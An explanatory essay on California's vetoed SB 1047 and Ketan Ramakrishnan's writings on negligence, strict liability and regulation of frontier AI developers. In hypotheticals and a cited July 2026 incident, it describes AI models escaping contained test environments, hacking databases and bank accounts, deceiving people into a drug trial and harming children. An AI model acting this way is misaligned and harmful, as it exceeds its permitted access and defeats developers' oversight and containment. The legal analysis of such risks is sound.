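# Ketan Ramakrishnan on California's SB 1047 and the liability of frontier AI developers

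## What was SB 1047, and what has Ramakrishnan written about it?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. The California bill was aimed at frontier AI developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy research institute, called a feat that had eluded Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

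The final version of the bill required these companies to take "reasonable care", a phrase from tort law. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a tort scholar and associate professor at Yale Law School, has written at length about what tort law already requires of AI developers, but much less about the bill.

### Tort law, negligence and regulation

Tort law is the civil law under which injured people sue those who wrongly harmed them. Judges have made most of it while deciding cases, each US state has its own version, and a legislature can change the rules by statute. The most general tort is negligence, which means causing injury by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is the precaution a reasonable person or company would take against foreseeable harm in the circumstances. People and companies owe this care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. California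 also has this rule in a statute, section 1714 of its Civil Code, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee cited when it analysed SB 1047 in spring 2024.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took all reasonable care. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and they rarely add to the list. Unlike either form of liability, ex ante regulation applies before any harm occurs. Legislatures or agencies set the required precautions, officials check whether companies have taken them, and a company can be penalized even if nobody has been harmed.

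A hypothetical case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) shows the difference. A company's researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a gap in the containment measures, spreads to millions of machines and does serious property damage. In a negligence suit, the court would ask whether the containment was reasonably careful. Under strict liability, the company would be liable for the damage even if it was. A regulator enforcing a containment standard could have intervened before the test began.

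### From introduction to passage

The text that Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required more of developers than the version that reached the governor and defined the models it covered less precisely. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs in total (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training), as well as models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. It set no minimum training cost.

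Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. A capability was hazardous if it would make mass-casualty weapons, or cyberattacks costing $500 million or more, significantly easier to bring about. A developer that made the determination had to certify its basis, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make it had to follow a safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing and safeguards. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the company would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would prevent the harm.

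The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1 according to a June committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The analysis already includes the cost test that later became one of the bill's best-known features. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August.

The amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August mattered most for liability. As THE Journal reported in *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), they replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties, dropped the Frontier Model Division, and set a new threshold for fine-tuned models (existing models trained further on additional data). They also changed the standard of conduct from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which the bill campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* also lists.

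The successive texts confirm this, with one qualification. The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), drops the Frontier Model Division but creates a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, with power to approve that agency's regulations. The standard also shifted from the outcome to the developer's conduct. The February text required the protocol to give assurance of a result, while the final text required it to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

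The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists 48 ayes. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, also from Wiener's office. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

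### What the final text required

To be a "covered model", a model had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain the cost threshold as a response to the complaint that falling prices would soon cause the bill to cover far more than frontier models. They describe the compute threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4 and its contemporaries. (Their paper mistakenly expands FLOPs as operations "per second", but the bill counts total operations.) From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could change the compute threshold, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation.

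Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. Below that threshold they had no developer duties, and the original developer's duties were meant to extend to the modified copy as a "covered model derivative". The clause on derivatives is oddly drafted, because it covers fine-tuned copies that stay within 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less outside both definitions. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which was presumably the intention.

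The main duties all referred to "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The term excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

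The text that the California Legislature passed set out the developer's obligations roughly in the order of a model's life:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and adopt a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown. Senior staff had to answer for compliance, and the public would see a redacted copy.
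- Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not go ahead.
- Each year it had to review its procedures and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor annually.
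- It had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them.

The bill protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to state officials, and it required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. It largely let developers choose which tests and safeguards to use.

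Ball and Ramakrishnan summarize the bill as two components: safety plans, and a legal duty to take reasonable care against critical harms, which the Attorney General could enforce. This division helps in reading Ramakrishnan's other work, because the first component is ex ante regulation and the second comes from tort law. An argument for relying on one of them is not necessarily an argument for or against a bill that contained both.

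### Ramakrishnan's writings on AI liability

Ramakrishnan wrote the first of the relevant pieces with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. It appeared in the online journal Lawfare on 24 May 2024, three days after the Senate vote. They consider what tort law could do about frontier AI before and after regulation arrives. They give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role and say that, if forced to choose between tort law and administrative regulation, "we should probably choose" regulation.

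On 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly vote, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. The report is a primer for developers and policymakers on existing liability law. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite it to show that the common law already imposes a duty of reasonable care.

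Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, then published their own paper with the Carnegie Endowment on 7 July 2025. Ball finished his share before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The paper proposes entity-based regulation, under which a law on frontier AI would cover companies based on features such as their research spending rather than the properties of a particular model.

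Ramakrishnan develops his views most fully in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a sole-authored article published in the Yale Journal on Regulation in 2026. Much of the earlier scholarship had favoured strict liability or other special regimes for AI, but he offers a "qualified defense" of negligence as the foundation of tort law's role in governing frontier models. He does not think tort law is enough, and he ends by calling for ex ante regulation in which officials or independent experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

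Ramakrishnan is also an associate reporter on the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, which means he is one of the scholars responsible for drafting. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and American courts often follow its restatements of the law.

### What he has said about the bill itself

Ramakrishnan's most direct comment on the bill appears in an essay by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, published soon after the August amendments, Marcus reports a telephone conversation with him. He paraphrases Ramakrishnan as saying that on liability the bill mostly clarified what would probably be the law already, though few people knew it. He also quotes him as saying that tort liability and the duty of reasonable care "apply to AI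 developers, just like everyone else", but that tort law cannot deter people "if they don't know the law exists and applies to them." This is a reason to value the clarification, but the conclusion that Newsom should sign the bill is Marcus's own. The remark does not address the audits, the protocols or the compute threshold.

On 24 September 2024, five days before the veto, the Wall Street Journal published Ramakrishnan's op-ed *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*. He quotes two passages from it in a footnote to the 2026 article. In one, he suggests that "instituting command-and-control regulation may be premature", because understanding of AI safety was young and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In the other, he proposes building on the common law of torts instead. Neither passage names SB 1047, and they could be read as supporting or opposing the bill, which built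 on the duty of reasonable care but also prescribed audits and reports. He has since revised the premise, writing that highly dangerous capabilities "are now emerging."

The Carnegie paper has the longest discussion of the bill, though a deliberately narrow one. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047 as the most prominent American proposal for regulating AI models as such, criticise its reliance on training compute to decide who is covered, and leave the wider debate over its merits "mostly aside". One likely reason is that the two disagree about liability. A note in the paper cites Ball's work and Ramakrishnan's for "differing views" on whether regulation should displace tort law or harness it. The paper doesn't discuss the bill's duty of care, but given this disagreement, the omission is weak evidence of what Ramakrishnan thinks of it. Ramakrishnan doesn't say whether Newsom should have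 signed the bill in the paper, in his remark to Marcus, or in the passages Marcus reprinted from the op-ed.

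## How far did the bill's duty of reasonable care follow existing negligence law?

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that SB 1047 would have "created legal duties", then add in brackets that it may instead have "codified and more concretely specified background legal duties". If the bill's duty of care was new, the veto released developers from it. If it already existed, developers still owe it, and the public lost only the extra detail and enforcement from the veto. Ramakrishnan told Marcus that on liability the bill mostly clarified the law, which favours the second description.

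The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) can be read as either assuming an existing duty of reasonable care or creating one. Its clause on safety and security protocols mentions the developer's "duty to take reasonable care" as if the duty already existed, but other clauses impose such a duty directly. Before training, a developer had to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. How much these clauses added depends on what negligence law already required.

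### What developers already owed

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and injury. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it by taking less than reasonable care. The breach must have caused the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it and was a foreseeable enough result. The injury must also be a kind the law compensates. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, the primer Ramakrishnan wrote with Smith and Downey, covers these elements and other possible grounds for suing a developer, such as products liability and public nuisance.

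When a model injures someone or damages property, a duty of care is usually easy to establish. In California, section 1714 of the Civil Code already imposes one. The primer's key findings, which the blog post *AI Liability* (2024) reproduces, state that this general duty "applies by default to AI developers", even without AI legislation. A Lawfare article that discussed the California bill also noted that courts could allow negligence claims against developers without waiting for legislation. Section 1714.46, a 2025 addition to the Civil Code that Ramakrishnan cites, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

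Breach is harder to predict, because juries apply the broad standard of reasonable care to the facts of each case. They give a lot of weight to industry custom. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey explain that omitting a precaution most companies take is strong evidence of negligence, especially if the company did nothing comparably rigorous instead. They advise developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, monitor use, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and install safeguards against misuse. SB 1047 would have made much of this advice compulsory for covered models.

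Violating a statute can be even stronger evidence of negligence than departing from custom. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts often treat a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence if the statute was meant to protect people from the sort of harm that occurred. Complying with regulations doesn't protect a developer to the same degree, because compliance is only evidence of reasonable care unless the legislature has decided otherwise.

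The least settled question is whether a developer is liable when somebody else misuses its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider it plausible that the developer would be liable in the case of the escaped worm and in two hypothetical cases that involve a released model. In one, a user tells the model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the other, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating it or giving it effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The criminal could not have built it without the model, or if the safeguards had been reasonably effective.

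If a criminal misused a model, the developer would argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of causation. Most American courts now reject that argument if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, but Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey note that some require it to have been especially foreseeable. Public warnings about AI misuse and the precautions that leading developers already take would help a plaintiff, while the novelty of the risks would help the developer. Some courts refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable misuse, as in suits against gun manufacturers, so the outcome for AI could vary by state.

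Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should have no liability for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but he does not try to settle how far liability should extend. He accepts that courts may need to limit the duty in many contexts. He cites, among other precedents, the rule that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences.

### What the final text would have changed

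The bill used the vocabulary of negligence but attached it to a narrower set of dangers and a different system of enforcement.

| | Negligence law | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Anyone whose activities foreseeably endanger others | Developers of covered models |
| Harm the duty concerns | Mainly bodily injury and property damage, of any size | Critical harm that a model causes or "materially enables" |
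| What counts as reasonable care | A case-by-case judgment that draws on custom, statutes and expert evidence | A similar judgment with four listed considerations, plus compulsory protocols, tests and audits |
| Who may sue | The injured person | The Attorney General |
| Remedies | Compensation, and in some cases punitive damages or an injunction | Civil penalties, damages, punitive damages, injunctions and legal costs |
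| Whether harm must have occurred | Yes, for damages | No, but the main penalties require actual harm or an imminent threat |

On the standard of care itself, the bill stayed close to existing law. It listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
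- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

The comparison with other developers is a version of the custom evidence that courts already use. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that under ordinary negligence law, a company may avoid studying the risks of its models because its records could later help a plaintiff. The consideration about investigation would have helped with this problem. One solution they suggest is for legislatures to make such research count as evidence of care, and the bill came close to doing this.

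The bill went further than existing negligence law on misuse. It covered harm that a model "materially enables", which made guarding against misuse part of the developer's statutory duty. The Attorney General would not have had to persuade a court that developers owe this duty. The duty also covered modified copies of the model that counted as derivatives, whereas under negligence law it is unclear how much responsibility the original developer has for other people's modifications.

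The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm may have been stricter than common-law negligence. Unlike the clauses on safeguards, it did not mention reasonable care. Read literally, it could have applied to a developer that tested its model carefully and still missed a serious danger. A court might well have avoided that result, since whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on what the developer could have known.

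The bill departed most from negligence law in its enforcement, because injured people could not have sued under it. It preserved their existing claims, however, by making its duties "cumulative with any other duties" under other law. It might even have strengthened those claims, because a victim could have used a missing protocol or a skipped test as evidence of negligence. A breach of the general duty of reasonable care would have been less useful as evidence, because the victim would have had to prove a lack of reasonable care to establish the breach. The developer could also have argued that the statute was meant to prevent catastrophes and was irrelevant to a smaller loss.

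### One cyberattack under both regimes

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the computing power to train a covered model and releases it without the safeguards that its competitors use. An attacker gets precise instructions from the model that an ordinary person could not have found elsewhere, and uses them against a water utility's control systems. Those safeguards would have stopped the model from giving these instructions.

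If the attack does $5 million of damage to the utility's pumps and control equipment, the utility has a plausible negligence claim against the developer. It can point to the competitors' safeguards to show breach and to the attacker's dependence on the model to show causation. The main obstacle is that some courts might deny liability because the attacker committed a crime. If the claim succeeds, the utility can recover the $5 million.

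The bill could apply even though the damage is far below the $500 million threshold for critical harm from a cyberattack. That threshold defined the danger that developers had to guard against, not a minimum loss for enforcement. If the release created an unreasonable risk of a much larger attack, the developer violated the bill even though the actual attack was small. Because the violation damaged property, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or $20 million. (The limit for later violations was 30 percent.) If the model could never have contributed to anything worse than a $5 million attack, the developer would not have violated the duty of care.

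Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the Attorney General's power as a power to seek damages for critical harms. The final text is broader, listing "monetary damages" among the remedies for any violation. It has no rule on whose losses the damages would cover or how the money would reach victims. Penalties would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund.

If the attack does $600 million of damage, the utility and other victims with damaged property could bring the same kind of negligence claim, but collecting the money would be harder. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn that a large-scale harm could lead to suits in many states under different rules, and that the liability could bankrupt the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges also sometimes limit liability because they consider its total size unfair.

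This would be a critical harm under the bill, because the model gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure and the damage exceeded $500 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $20 million, about 3 percent of the loss, so the claim for damages would matter much more. The bill also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its users, and it let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying. But it did not require developers to carry insurance, so a developer with too few assets still could not have paid in full.

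**The utility stops the attack before it does any damage.** Without an injury, there is no negligence claim for damages. The utility may have spent money responding to the attack, but negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. Under the bill, by contrast, the Attorney General could have sued over the unsafe release and asked for an injunction. The Attorney General could also have sought a penalty if the violation amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", which a nearly successful attack on a water supply probably would. The bill would therefore have let the state act on a dangerous release before anyone was hurt, a power that victims lack under negligence law.

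### Gaps in negligence law

In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should fill two gaps in negligence law. The first, which he calls the "remedial black-hole problem", is that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, or its chatbot to behave sexually towards a child and cause severe distress, the victim may have no negligence claim under existing doctrine. The same problem could arise in the 2024 hypothetical about the model that hacks into bank accounts, because the account holders' losses might be purely economic.

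He proposes expanding the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts (wrongs such as fraud and battery) if a human performed them. The developer would still be liable only if it had been careless. As an alternative, or an addition, he suggests a duty to take care not to cause economic or emotional injury by releasing models that violate clear expectations of safety.

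SB 1047's definition of critical harm drew a similar comparison with human crimes in the part that covered models acting with little oversight. That part included "property loss" as well as property damage, so a theft of $500 million by a model might have qualified. But the bill would not have helped an individual defrauded customer, and it did not cover emotional injury. At most, it would have filled this gap for catastrophic economic losses, and only through a suit by the Attorney General.

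The other gap concerns proof of breach. Ramakrishnan expects that if a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, the family could usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. He cites a Florida federal court's refusal in 2025 to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's alleged role in a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle. But finding evidence of carelessness is expensive, and the cost and uncertainty could reduce families' settlements or discourage them from suing.

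He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If the plaintiff shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could infer, without further evidence of breach, that the developer had been careless. Courts already allow a similar inference in some accident cases and in products liability. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's specific intentions. They could instead leave the term undefined at first, as they did with a product "defect".

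SB 1047 contained no such inference, so the Attorney General would still have had to prove a lack of reasonable care. But the bill would have made evidence easier to find by requiring developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, and to keep test records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Private plaintiffs could have used the published documents and asked a court to order disclosure of the rest. This material would have helped most in cases about catastrophic risks, since the bill did not require developers to test for the kind of harm at issue in *Garcia*.

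The bill also addressed the difficulty of proving causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank details are stolen may never learn that an AI model was involved. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure that its actions, and any resulting critical harms, could be traced back to the model. Like the documentation rules, this requirement would have supplied evidence that plaintiffs need in negligence cases but that negligence law does not require companies to create in advance.

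Ramakrishnan cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. The incident resembles the escaped-worm case that he and his co-authors imagined two years earlier, and a negligence suit would raise the same question about containment. A court would also have to decide whether the intrusion caused property damage or only financial loss. SB 1047's pre-release duties might not have covered a model still in testing, but the duties that began before training would have, if the model met the bill's thresholds. The Attorney General would still have had to connect the failure to an unreasonable risk of critical harm or to a breach of a more specific requirement, such as the cybersecurity rules.

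## How do the liability arguments for and against the bill fare on his account?

Supporters of SB 1047 said that developers already owed the duty of care it described. Opponents said that existing law was enough and that the bill's liability would do great damage. The law professor Gabriel Weil thought the bill was too weak. Ramakrishnan has answered several of these arguments as claims about AI liability in general, but rarely as claims about the bill. He has not applied his general answers to SB 1047 himself.

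### Did developers already owe the duty?

Wiener made the supporters' case in a letter of 1 July 2024 to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. As Andreessen Horowitz (2024) paraphrased it in reply, he argued that the bill created no new liability for startups, because it exempted cheaper models and because developers were already liable under existing law. The bill then still required "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, not the negligence standard of "reasonable care". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), "reasonable assurance" was probably the stricter standard. Wiener's claim therefore fits the final text better than the version he was defending.

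Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, defended the amended version on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said the phrase "reasonable care" was partly there to remind companies of responsibilities they already had. He thought many people in the industry had wrongly generalized from Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and assumed that nobody could sue over software. Two days before the veto, Brookings similarly wrote that the final text "largely clarifies what reasonable care means for frontier development".

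Ramakrishnan's account backs the bill's supporters where a developer's own carelessness injures people or damages property. It gives them less support where others misuse a model, because he regards the extent of that liability as unsettled. The audits and the Attorney General's powers went beyond negligence law. It is therefore fair to say that the bill's central duty clarified existing law, but not that the whole bill did.

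In its letter of 2 August, written before the final amendments, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the existing duty was very limited, because contracts between developers and users govern most software and courts defer to those contracts by barring negligence claims for purely economic loss. Courts do apply that rule, but the critical harms in the bill were mainly deaths and property damage, and most of the victims would have had no contract with the developer. Calvin made the same point about open-source licences, arguing that a disclaimer binds the person who accepts the licence but not a stranger whom the model harms.

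### Can a duty be both redundant and ruinous?

Andreessen Horowitz also called the bill unnecessary, because criminal law already prohibits making biological weapons and carrying out large cyberattacks. In the same letter, it said the bill's remedies went "well beyond existing tort law". Both claims can be true, because the criminal statutes punish the attacker, while the bill would have penalized the developer. But that makes the criminal statutes a poor substitute for the bill, since they do not require a developer to test its model or secure it against theft.

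It is harder to argue both that developers already owe reasonable care and that a statute requiring it would ruin them. If the two duties are the same, most of the burden comes from the common law, and a veto does not remove it. Brookings applied this reasoning to open release, arguing that the bill's effect mattered only insofar as tort law did not already impose similar standards.

Restating an old duty can still raise companies' costs. Companies that had ignored the duty would begin to spend money on meeting it, which is the effect Ramakrishnan had in mind when he told Marcus that tort law cannot deter people who don't know it applies to them. A public enforcer also makes it more likely that a company will have to pay for a breach. The protocols, tests and audits cost money too. Calvin put their cost at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or less than $10 million for a $100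 million model. This is an advocate's estimate, and Andreessen Horowitz had argued earlier that month that even well-funded startups spend most of their money on computing power and have little left for lawyers. Still, a cost of that size would burden a company that can afford the training run, but would not ruin it.

### Vagueness and open release

Andreessen Horowitz called the bill "troublingly vague" and complained that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety. In *SB 1047 is amended*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball objected more narrowly that the amended text's "reasonable care" standard was murky, for example when applied to versions of a model that other people had fine-tuned.

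On Ramakrishnan's account, some vagueness is useful, because general-purpose models can cause harm in more ways than a legislature could list, and a flexible duty covers the ones it missed. Yet he and his co-authors conceded in 2024 that there was little if any case law on companies developing such models, and they wanted statutes to spell out which precautions reasonable care requires. SB 1047 did some of this through its compulsory protocols and its list of considerations, so the charge of vagueness applies more strongly to the common law than to the bill. Ball's complaint about fine-tuning still holds, because the bill gave developers little guidance on how much modification by third parties they had to anticipate.

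The more serious objection concerned liability for misuse. The Carnegie Endowment reports that opponents warned the bill would devastate the open ecosystem that small developers depend on. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued on X in June 2024 that liability should attach to "specific implementations" built for particular customers, not to base models. Ramakrishnan cites this post as an example of the position that developers should have no liability for misuse, which he calls indefensible.

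But he shares part of the worry behind it. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. He does not think the developer in either case should be liable merely for releasing the model. He also gives weight to the benefits of open release, which include independent safety research, privacy and less concentrated market power. He adds that once strong hacking abilities are common, releasing one more model that has them might help defenders more than attackers.

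Negligence law can take these benefits into account. Calvin's test case was a future Llama model from Meta that can easily attack critical infrastructure. Meta discovers this, adds a safeguard and publishes the model. Somebody then cheaply removes the safeguard and causes a catastrophe. (Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.) A court following Ramakrishnan's approach would ask how much the release added to what attackers could already do and what it gave to defenders and researchers. It would also ask whether Meta could have kept most of the benefit by giving infrastructure operators access first. The bill's phrase "unreasonable risk" would have let a court ask the same questions.

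His account supports the critics on one point. He expects even negligence liability to discourage some useful releases, because litigation is expensive and juries make mistakes. He therefore suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, sometimes by ruling that the developer owed no duty. A judge could not easily have ruled that way in a case under SB 1047, because the statute itself would have imposed the duty. The bill would therefore have removed one of the protections he relies on, though only in suits by the Attorney General over catastrophic risks.

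### Weil's case for strict liability

*The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil 2024) addresses the spring version of the bill, which used a "reasonable assurance" standard. Weil considered its rules reasonable but inadequate. Since nobody knows how to make frontier systems safe, a company could follow every established practice and still cause a catastrophe. If it had reasonably but wrongly concluded that its model had no hazardous capabilities, it would not even have violated the bill. Weil wanted developers to pay for harm arising from the inherent danger of their systems even if they had been careful, so that they would look for better safety methods instead of just meeting formal requirements. The August change to "reasonable care" moved the bill further from this goal.

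Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million in profit and bring $900 million in benefits to people who do not pay for them, but would cause $300 million in expected harm even with due care. Releasing the model would leave society $700 million better off. Under strict liability, however, the developer would lose $200 million, so it would not release the model.

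Under negligence, the developer would release the model and owe nothing for harm that due care could not have prevented, so the victims would bear the $300 million loss. Ramakrishnan accepts that tort law may deny some injured people compensation to avoid suppressing benefits to others, but going uncompensated in this example is a large sacrifice to ask of the victims.

Van der Merwe and colleagues had already raised the point about outside benefits in May 2024, and Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should reward those benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example, any subsidy above $200 million would make the release profitable, and the victims would still be compensated. Weil also argued that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires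 in a highly technical field, and that it gives developers a reason to invent new precautions, while negligence requires only well-established ones.

In 2026 Ramakrishnan answered that a general subsidy would not correct a developer's decisions about particular features. Suppose that letting a model answer questions about safe doses of a medicine would add $1 million of profit, $9 million of benefit to others and $3 million of expected harm. A developer liable for that harm would lose $2 million by offering the feature, even after receiving a general subsidy, so it would train the model to refuse. Only a subsidy tied to that feature would change the decision, and he doubts that a legislature would enact such a fine-grained scheme or that officials could easily run it.

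This reply is strong for the everyday uses of a general-purpose model but weaker for the dangers that SB 1047 addressed, because far fewer people would benefit from public access to a model that can design new pathogens. Ramakrishnan considers limiting strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" capabilities and rejects that too. In computer security, for example, the ability to attack infrastructure is hard to separate from the ability to find flaws in code, which defenders also need. He argues that any line between them would rest on the same judgments about risk and justification that courts make openly under negligence law. The ability to design pathogens looks easier to separate from useful capabilities, and there his objection depends more on his argument about bankruptcy.

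The two also disagree about harm that no known precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that negligence "has no purchase" in such cases, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has said much the same of companies that sell a drug they should know is too harmful for anyone to use. If the outside benefits in the first example were $100 million instead of $900 million, the release would leave society $100 million worse off, and a court could find the release itself negligent. SB 1047 would have put this principle into statute for catastrophic risks by prohibiting release if an unreasonable risk remained. That would have addressed part of Weil's complaint without strict liability.

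### Harms too large to pay for

Both scholars accept that ordinary damages cannot properly deter a harm so large that paying for it would bankrupt the developer. Weil proposes to charge developers for the risk of such harms when their systems cause smaller harms. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost would be $2 billion, so each victim should receive $20 million in punitive damages.

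Weil admits that current law usually reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and that juries would struggle to estimate such risks. In his article on the bill, he welcomed its provision for punitive damages but wanted it to base them on the size of the uninsurable risk and to require developers of hazardous models to carry insurance. The final text included neither change.

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of bankruptcy is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. A company that would lose everything in any catastrophe gains little under strict liability from making the catastrophe less severe, but under negligence it can escape liability by being careful. He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The last three columns use his figures for a calculation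 he does not make. They add the cost of each regime to the assets the developer can expect to lose, assuming it cares only about money and can predict what the court will require.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
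|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | **$60 million** | $60 million | **$60 million** |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | **$50 million** | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The developer chooses the cheapest option in each column, shown in bold. Under strict liability, it chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced regime if that is what courts require, which supports Ramakrishnan's argument. But the comprehensive regime is much better for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but reduces the expected harm by $800 million. If courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer does better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. His example therefore shows a limited advantage for negligence, and more strongly supports his view that tort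 law needs regulation alongside it.

He also worries about what a developer might do after a disaster. If it expects a ruinous judgment, it has little left to lose and might race even faster towards more powerful AI in the hope of earning enough to survive.

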